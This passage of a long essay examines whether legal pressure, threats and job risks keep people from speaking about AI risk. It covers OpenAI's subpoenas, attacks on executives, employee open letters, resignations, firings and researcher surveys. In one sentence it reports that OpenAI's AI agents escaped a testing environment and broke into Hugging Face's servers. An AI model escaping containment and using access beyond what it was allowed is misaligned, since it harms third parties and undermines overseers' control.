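Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the text of the nine requests to Encode so that people could judge them for themselves. The blogger thezvi reproduces them in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned links to Musk or his associates, and in some cases to Meta or the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit. A sixth concerned a bid to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further:

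- all of Encode's funders, with the amounts and dates of their contributions
- every document about OpenAI's governance and any possible change to it
- every document about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any that involved Musk

Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation, and said that lawyers normally begin by requesting "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the firm that arranged delivery had telephoned Calvin in advance. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only suggested ways to harmonise the bill with other standards. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, was blunter with reporters, accusing the groups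 of dodging questions about whether their backers held shares in rival companies worth billions.

OpenAI's interest in who funded the groups doesn't explain everything it asked for, although it is reasonable to want to know who pays for advocacy, and readers of Verdon's posts had the same interest. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped some of the subpoenaed groups, pointed out that Encode's brief already included funding information. He added that three of the other groups, including the Midas Project, had filed no brief. They had all campaigned against the restructuring. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see the relevance to Musk's lawsuit. In August a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover efforts said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was asking for.

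None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in twenty years of covering such cases, thought that aggressive lawyers might have acted without close supervision. But the legal expense and trouble matter more than the motive to whether people stay silent. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston soon learned that he did not have to hand over everything, but he needed a lawyer to tell him. When he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused him, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said, "and that's another way of constraining speech."

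The subpoenas also threatened people who had not been publicly named. The Midas Project had helped produce a 50-page report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. It had also organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures and held private information about the signatories. If The Midas Project had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned who its critics' sources were. Confidential sources and pseudonymous writers who take every precaution can therefore still be exposed if someone who knows their identity fails to resist a legal demand.

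Both men went on speaking. Calvin said nothing in detail for several weeks because, he said in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), he didn't want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow the bill. He published his account in October, after the governor had signed the bill, and called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life". Johnston wrote that OpenAI's tactic hadn't worked on him but might have if he had been "a bit more green" or more easily intimidated.

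Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company publicly, which he said was "possibly a risk to my whole career". But TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported in October 2025 that many of the leaders of other nonprofits contacted for the article would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. They were reacting both to the subpoenas and to accusations by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Their insistence on anonymity is the best evidence in any of these cases that an attack changed how onlookers behaved. They kept criticising but withheld their names, so the public heard the criticism without knowing who was making it or whether they had interests of their own.

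The subpoenas may also have hurt the debate by changing its subject. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people were now discussing the subpoenas when they should have been discussing what would happen to the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Calvin had kept quiet to avoid this kind of distraction.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home and threats to company staff

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to kill Altman and, after the attack, tried to set fire to a related business, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney announced separate charges, including attempted murder. The man pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set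 a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Police say they found a document on him titled "Your Last Warning". According to Local News Matters (2026), it advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and purported home addresses. Lists like this make targeting doxxing dangerous. Altman could never have hidden his connection to OpenAI, but people can still make an executive's home address harder to find.

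In November 2025, before the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack people at its San Francisco offices. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), reports that five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was going to be killed. He said he had come to warn someone, and police made no arrest. In the same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened extreme violence against the children of employees, who may never have spoken publicly about AI themselves.

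In *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, Lin (2026) reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. In 2025, before the attack on Altman, Anthropic spent more than four times the salary of Amodei, its chief executive, on his security. A large company can afford this, but a three-person nonprofit or an academic critic could not. Wealth also lets executives keep speaking despite threats that might silence others.

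Even so, the threats may be changing what executives say. Ellis and colleagues found that some were reconsidering how they talked about their products to an increasingly wary public. This resembles the softening that Penney's conformity theory predicts. But a company worried about its sales would also speak more gently to an angry public, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether executives were being cautious because of violence or sales.

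### Whether warnings about AI invite violence

Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, reported for the Associated Press that the suspect had written about AI's risk to humanity and human extinction. Their headline in Fortune called him an "AI doomer", a mocking term for people who think AI is likely to end in catastrophe. A week after the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that the debate had two extremes, one promising lives of leisure in beachside homes and the other made up of "doomers" with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

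The case for blaming the warnings is that someone who sincerely believes a few executives are about to cause everyone's death can see killing one of them as self-defence. On this view, writers who describe those executives as reckless with billions of lives should expect some unstable reader to draw this conclusion, and should choose their words carefully.

AI safety advocates answer that a forecast of disaster is different from a call to kill, and that suppressing a correct forecast would be far more dangerous than publishing it. The executives have made such forecasts too. In 2023 Altman and Amodei both signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people inside the industry accept part of the blame. Roon, a pseudonymous account that many believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, wrote that week that AI companies were destroying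 public trust in AI through their lobbyists, publicity and lawsuits against one another. Fortune (2026) quoted the post in an article about rising violence and named the employee people suspected of writing it.

The incidents suggest that fear of extinction is only one motive. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired a dozen bullets at the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Futurism. Disputes about data centres usually concern water, electricity and land. The man who allegedly threatened Anthropic employees' children was complaining of theft. People were also already attacking executives for reasons unrelated to AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the suspect in the Altman case had written online messages calling for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, an allusion to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing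 the head of a health insurance company in 2024.

Warnings about AI may still have contributed to the attack on Altman. The attacker's writings can show what he believed, but not whether he would have found another cause if he had never read about AI. They also don't justify holding everyone who shares his forecast responsible for what he did, since many thousands of people have read the same arguments without attacking anyone.

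This dispute could itself deter speech. A researcher who thinks extinction is likely may tone down an article to avoid being blamed for the next attack, even if no one has threatened them. Heavier security could have a similar effect on protesters. In September 2026, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that the company was building a system to monitor activism against AI. Anthropic had an obvious reason to look out for violence after that spring's events, but peaceful campaigners may stay at home if they expect to appear in the same files as a would-be killer. Both effects are so far predictions from theory, since nobody has counted the articles researchers toned down or the protests people skipped.

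### What can be learned from cases

These cases show that the danger is real and depends on a person's position. Well-known executives face violence, small groups campaigning against a rich company face legal costs, and pseudonymous writers become targets for reporters once they have a large audience. Gebru's case also shows that an employer and a crowd of strangers can attack the same person in quick succession.

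Pseudonyms would probably most help the people who appear in these cases only in passing, such as the former employees who spoke to the Midas Project in confidence. A pseudonym can't hide the head of a company, an organisation that files briefs in court, or a researcher whose employer reviews her papers. Alexander and Verdon did use pseudonyms, which worked until national publications took an interest in them.

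Such reports don't show how common attacks are. Field's count of seven nonprofits is a minimum, because it includes only groups that chose to reveal their subpoenas. Estimating the risk of a subpoena would also require knowing how many groups had criticised OpenAI without receiving one. The Tech Oversight Project, which published the report on OpenAI jointly with the Midas Project, may be one such group, since it had not reported being served. A graduate student also can't use a sevenfold rise in threats to executives to estimate how likely a critical blog post is to bring a threat.

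These cases are also a poor measure of how often attacks silence people. Almost all the targets kept speaking or soon started again, but reporters learned of the subpoenas largely because the recipients talked about them. A group that received one and quietly dropped its campaign would be missing from the record.

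## Who speaks publicly about AI risk, and what people say holds them back

Employees of AI companies often see dangerous behaviour in new models before outsiders do, and they depend on those companies for their pay, so if fear keeps people quiet about AI risk, it ought to affect them. They have also left an unusually good public record, because many have signed open letters that let signers choose whether to give their names.

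### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws focus on illegal activity and governments had not yet regulated many of these risks. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget.

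Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The thirteen wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation" and that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns with outsiders. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 267 anonymous ones listed only by employer.

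| Signatories | Total | Named | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, former employees | 8 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| *A Right to Warn*, serving employees | 5 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, launch day | 1,134 | 867 | 267 | 24% |

More people signed over the following days, and by 2 August the developer Simon Willison was quoting a total of 1,324.

The two letters are weak evidence that employees lost their fear in two years, because the first row of figures for serving staff covers only five people and the letters asked for different things. In 2024 the signatories accused their employers of having strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The 2026 signatories asked the government for something their employers also wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2026 letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI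 had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

It is more surprising that 267 people withheld their names given that much support from leadership. They gave no reasons. Some may have worried about a future employer, the US government or online abuse, and others may just dislike having their names on the internet.

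Meta's staff were in a harder position. On the day the letter appeared, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sixty-two people from Meta signed anyway, including the chief scientist of its AI division.

The organisers also made signing easier by keeping the wording mild. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this struck a good balance between how much a letter says and how many people will sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". The letter's first sentence describes a better future as "not guaranteed", which Soares thought a feeble way to report that experts put the chance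 of destroying civilisation at between 2 per cent and over 90 per cent. The 867 signatures therefore measure public support for a cautious statement, and some signatories may privately believe something much more alarming.

A few signatories went further in comments under their own names. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, described building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them as "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

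The two lists also hint at what happens to people who speak. Three of the seven people named on the 2024 letter are also on the 2026 list: Nanda, still at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both at Anthropic. Joshua Achiam, who had feared for his career when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, was still at OpenAI when he signed in 2026, though he no longer led mission alignment. Criticising one AI company evidently doesn't bar someone from working at another. But these are well-regarded researchers that rival companies want to hire, and a recruiter or junior engineer could not count on the same treatment.

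### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the AI race, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

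Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but had expressed fear to him in private. If he is right, some of the most powerful people in the industry were practicing a mild form of preference falsification.

Current colleagues soon backed Coxon under their own names. In posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making an AI far more capable than humans act as humans intend). Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According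 to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

On one reading, fear was never strong. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names six weeks earlier. Well-known figures had also been giving similar warnings for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk, who put it as high as 20. Such an opinion is hardly taboo at a company whose chief executive shares it.

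On the other reading, people had been holding back until someone went first. Some of the July signatories described their letter this way. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in rival companies and countries can see that the others also want to slow down. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees who opposed some military uses of AI told colleagues that pressure from officials "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Hubinger and his colleagues spoke up soon after Coxon, as a threshold model would predict, but people with nothing to fear also reply quickly to a famous post because everyone is discussing it.

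A bigger problem for the second reading is that several people had spoken out before Coxon. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety when he resigned in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and paddo put it at 169 million by 13 September.

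Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to timing, since the public had turned against data centres during 2026, and partly to cascades, in which people take an idea more seriously because they keep seeing it. A post can start a cascade for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share it first. This could explain why millions of people read Coxon's posts, but the size of his audience has little to do with whether his colleagues had been afraid. The reports name only a handful of colleagues who publicly agreed.

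Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, shared Coxon's fear of extinction and admitted that the company had no plan, but added that he believed it was "trying its best". Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly only as he was leaving. Similarly, most of the people who gave their names in 2024 had already left the companies they were criticising. The record fits a narrower claim than either reading, that AI company staff can safely predict disaster but many are wary of blaming their employer for it.

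Leaving an AI company can also mean giving up shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before his shares in the company would have vested, or become his to keep. He said this proved he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Someone with a family and several years of unvested shares might choose differently.

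### Contracts and dismissals at OpenAI

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, Vox revealed in May 2024. Even mentioning the agreement could breach it, and those who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and later signed *A Right to Warn* under his own name. Quartz reports that he left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence.

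Altman apologised, and within days OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and promised not to cancel vested equity. When *A Right to Warn* appeared less than two weeks later, the four current OpenAI employees who signed it still withheld their names. Separate confidentiality rules still applied to them, and the promise about equity did not protect them from being fired.

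In October 2026, OpenAI revived this fear when it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a colleague of theirs on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

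OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but would not give details.

The researchers gave a different account in posts that *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes. Korbak said managers told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed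 OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They denied leaking a story to a news site about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name, but that is unlikely to be why they lost their jobs. OpenAI had endorsed the letter, and 394 of its employees eventually signed it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is second-hand testimony from people with a grievance. Confirmation from current employees would strengthen it, but those who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm it publicly.

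The claim could hold even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. If Wang misused an executive's email, the company had a reason to act, but colleagues who don't know what happened may still conclude that talking to outside evaluators is dangerous. The three researchers wrote that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". Such uncertainty would make cautious people avoid even permitted conversations, as both the deterrence and conformity theories predict. The next staff letter could test this. If a much larger share of OpenAI's signatories withhold their names than in July, without a similar rise at other companies, the dismissals would be a plausible cause.

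### Softening the message before officials

Some people who don't answer to an AI company also hold back. In the LessWrong essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

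Soares calls this softening cowardice and gives two main reasons for it. Some people are ashamed of a belief that sounds fringe, and listeners notice the shame and treat the belief as shameful. Others soften their message as a tactic because they expect a blunt one to fail. The people in the essay fear looking foolish or damaging their own cause, not harassment or doxxing.

The tactical argument has some force. A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived with weaker wording. Soares drew the opposite lesson, arguing that politicians had treated the bill as ordinary business regulation because nobody who really thinks everyone is going to die asks for annual safety reports. He concedes that the events seemed to support both views.

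Soares cites the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as evidence that plain speaking works. Five of the seven national security professionals they approached praised it strongly. But most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly. Soares was also asking readers to preorder the book, so he had an interest in finding the response encouraging.

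Soares's account of the dinner also relies on guesswork. He assumes that the other guests had bigger fears than they admitted, but some may really have been most worried about nuclear weapons. One commenter, who disagreed with him on many points, advised people to state their actual position plainly, even if it is only that the risk is real and society should do more about it.

### Which fears a pseudonym could relieve

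Pseudonyms are best suited to people who fear strangers, because a stranger who can't identify a writer can't easily find the writer's home or employer. But people rarely give this fear as a reason in these letters and essays. The clearest exception is *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an EA Forum guide for people in conflict with AI companies. It describes a threat from the leader of one such company, who allegedly said he could not control what other people might do out of love for the company. The author took this to mean physical danger, and advises readers to vary their routines and avoid being alone. Nobody has publicly confirmed the story, and the author says most people who work in AI will never need the advice.

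Fear of employers comes up far more often. A pseudonym can help an employee who wants to express a general opinion, such as that the industry is moving too fast. It is much less useful to someone with evidence of a particular failure, because the company may be able to work out which few people knew about it. A pseudonym also doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. And a pseudonymous critic gives up the credibility that comes from a known job. That credibility is why so many readers paid attention to Hubinger.

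Someone afraid of looking foolish could try out an argument under a pseudonym and abandon the name if it went badly. This might help a young researcher on a forum, but it would be no use at a dinner with a senator. It could also make Soares's problem worse, because the subject of extinction will continue to look disreputable if respectable people discuss it only under false names.

Another worry is losing access. An outside evaluator such as METR can examine a company's unreleased models only if the company allows it, and a policy adviser needs officials to keep talking to them. Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. An evaluator who worries about losing access might soften a report, and a pseudonym would not help because the company knows whom it invited.

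A pseudonym doesn't help people who think that speaking would do harm either, because a blunt warning that would defeat a bill would do so whoever wrote it. Nor does it help with warnings that the public might take for advertising. Axios found that many people had read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon could answer that suspicion by pointing to the shares he had given up, but a pseudonymous writer could not do the same without giving clues to their identity.

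Others may keep quiet because they see no point in speaking. In an appeal to fellow researchers at AI companies, Coxon asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He evidently thought fatalism, as well as fear, was holding them back. Someone who feels this way needs a reason to believe speaking would change something.

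### The people missing from the record

Employees who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* may have been afraid to, but they may also have disagreed with it or never heard of it. thezvi quotes Andrew Trask, who compared the signatories with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that about 1,095 of some 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed, or 4 per cent. The share was 9.8 per cent at Anthropic and 1.9 per cent at Google.

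About 25,000 employees did not sign. The list of signatures can't show how many of them agreed with the letter but were afraid to support it. If a tenth of them felt that way, that would be about 2,500 people, more than twice as many as signed. thezvi also thinks the organisers focused on senior staff, so many junior employees may not have been invited to sign.

Offering anonymity reduces this problem by bringing in some people who would otherwise be invisible, but they still have to trust the organisers. Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, said he had signed with his real name and the organisers decided it would be "cooler" to list him as Roon. The joke was harmless in his case, but it showed that the organisers knew who he was. Someone who feared a leak or a subpoena would have been safer not signing.

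A former employee who signed one of the agreements OpenAI used until 2024 could not criticise the company or explain their silence, so to an outsider they would have seemed to have left on good terms.

The record may be just as incomplete for people with the opposite opinion. To say so publicly, an Anthropic employee who thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense would have to contradict the chief executive, several co-founders and the head of alignment science. They could not use the letter to register dissent, even anonymously. One OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, expected signing to upset "accelerationist followers" and promised them to fight any permanent pause. Accelerationists who work at these companies may have expected that speaking up would upset their colleagues, and decided to say nothing.

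## Surveys of AI researchers and of harassed scientists

People who won't sign an open letter may still answer a confidential questionnaire, so a survey could ask AI researchers whether they keep any views on AI risk to themselves, and why. A brief search found no survey that asked this.

The nearest substitute is a question about lethal autonomous weapons. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues describe a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked researchers who opposed work on such weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of everyone who got the question, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out to the media or online.

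More people said they would risk their jobs than talk to a journalist. Some may have feared publicity, but others may have thought a private threat to resign would work better, or felt bound by confidentiality. The decision was also hypothetical, so some who said they would resign might not do so in real life.

Interviews suggest that a proper survey should ask about penalties short of dismissal. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes an employee of a leading AI company who expected that using its official reporting channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The employee was talking about internal complaints, but someone might expect the same after speaking publicly. A record of who lost their job would not include these penalties.

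In a neighbouring field, *Motivations and Barriers to Communicating Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports interviews with early-career researchers who were anxious about social media. Some of their worries had little to do with hostility. One feared that people "don't care", while others feared wasting time or having their ideas stolen. A questionnaire that offered only fear of attack as a reason for silence would miss these worries.

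### Private worry and public alarm

Confidential surveys about AI itself provide an indirect test of whether fear is suppressing alarm about AI. If it is, researchers should sound more worried in private than in public.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found little sign of this. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of those invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent of those who wrote an answer named existential risk. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent), jobs (7 per cent) or hype (5 per cent).

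The 3 per cent is a narrow count, because the team put "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and unspecified "safety" worries in separate categories. Adding all of these brings the total to at most 12 per cent, still a small minority. The true total may be lower, because one answer could fall into several categories.

The researchers were also more positive about AI than the public. Nine per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent in a 2023 survey of the UK public. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. If so, extinction gets more attention in public than in researchers' private answers, whereas suppression would produce the opposite.

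An older survey seems to point the other way. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI researchers' forecasts, wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals and got 2,778 responses (15 per cent). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, or 10 per cent under one of the wordings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the survey as finding that roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent.

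These results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to flood elections with misinformation. This person might well name misinformation as their single greatest worry, but their 5 per cent answer to a question about extinction would still be counted as evidence of widespread concern about human survival.

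Each wording also obscures part of what respondents think. An open question about the greatest worry can't distinguish a researcher who ranks extinction second from one who thinks the idea is absurd. Asking for a probability makes everyone consider extinction, including people who have never thought about it, and critics suspect that some respondents say 5 per cent when they mean a far smaller chance.

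O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future, and note that the group focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan's survey had a much lower response rate, excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires and reported no effort to measure how non-respondents differed.

AI Impacts has the stronger sample. It paid respondents and left risk out of the invitation, to limit the effect of people's opinions about risk on who replied. AI safety researchers were probably still more likely than others to take part, but only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of machines smarter than humans. The median was the same 5 per cent among those who had thought little or not at all about that subject. This makes it unlikely that committed safety advocates produced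 the result. But it also means that many respondents may have come up with a number on the spot, in which case they had not been suppressing a view.

Neither survey recorded what its respondents said in public. Most of the 2,778 AI researchers have probably never published an opinion on extinction. Fear could explain that, but they may also work on something else and never have been asked for one publicly.

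The surveys also provide little information about the staff of AI companies, who featured in most of the disputes over speaking out. About 77 per cent of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. In March 2024, Perrigo reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that a government-commissioned study had found significant concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. If the most worried people are concentrated in a few companies, a survey of the whole field could easily miss them.

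*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers some support for this, since the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it.

O'Donovan's figures could even reflect hidden scepticism. If researchers who think extinction is far-fetched stay out of the argument because they don't want to look reckless, the public debate will sound more alarmed than the field is. A simpler explanation is that journalists prefer to quote people who predict disaster. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it had no question about whether respondents had said the same things publicly.

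Both surveys are also out of date. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected their answers almost two years earlier. Since then, AI has become far more capable, more than a thousand AI company employees have called for ways to slow its development, and Jacob Coxon has resigned from Anthropic. Researchers' private opinions may have changed as much as the public debate has.

In a better test, researchers would ask two randomly chosen groups the same question, promising one group confidentiality and telling the other that they would publish each answer next to the respondent's name. If 40 per cent of the first group and only 25 per cent of the second put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent (these numbers are invented), publicity would probably explain the difference. The researchers would also have to count the dropouts in each group, because those with the most to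 hide might refuse to give a named answer.

### Harassment in other sciences

The best figures on harassment come from medicine, climate science and surveys of academics in general. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and Asia Research News republished its article on the results. The campaign group Global Witness surveyed climate scientists for *Global Hating* (2023). *Self-censorship among online harassment targets* (Celuch, Oksa and colleagues, 2023) used representative samples of Finnish academics, local politicians and media professionals. Tampere University's *Coping with online harassment depends on social media skills and strong support* (2024) adds the share who censored themselves.

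*Researchers in the Netherlands need guidance on coping with public engagement* (Research Professional News) gives a Dutch figure for fear of harassment from an international Economist Impact survey. *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* (The Conversation) describes a 2026 survey on the effects of US government policy.

| Sample | Question | Attacked | Withdrew or spoke more |
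|---|---|---|---|
| 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 | What happened after they spoke? | 22% received threats of physical or sexual violence; 15% received death threats | No share given |
| 468 climate scientists | Had their climate work brought online abuse? | 39% | Of those abused, 41% were less likely to post about climate and 23% more likely |
| 2,492 Finnish academics | Had they experienced online harassment over their work? | 30% | One in five harassed professionals censored themselves (academics, politicians and media staff combined) |
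| Dutch academics, number not given | Did they fear harassment if they went public? | No figure | No figure; 35% were afraid |
| 280 US scientists | Had they censored themselves since January 2025 for fear of harming their work or career? | No figure | 43% had told students or collaborators to be careful in public |

More visible scientists are much more likely to be attacked. Global Witness found that 73 per cent of climate scientists who appeared in the media at least once a month had suffered abuse, compared with 12 per cent of those who had never appeared. COVID-19 research shows a similar gap. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic* describes a survey by the journal Science in which 38 per cent of 510 researchers reported at least one type of attack. In Nature's survey, which covered only people who had spoken to the media, 81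 per cent reported at least occasional personal attacks. Nature's figures would therefore exaggerate the danger to a student writing a first blog post.

Abuse doesn't always make people quieter. Based on Global Witness's percentages, about 75 climate scientists felt less inclined to post and about 42 felt more inclined. If only the number of voices in the debate mattered, the second group would make up for much of the loss. Henschel (2025), in *When scientists are targeted, what helps?*, reports a representative German study in which severe attacks were rare and many scientists responded by engaging more.

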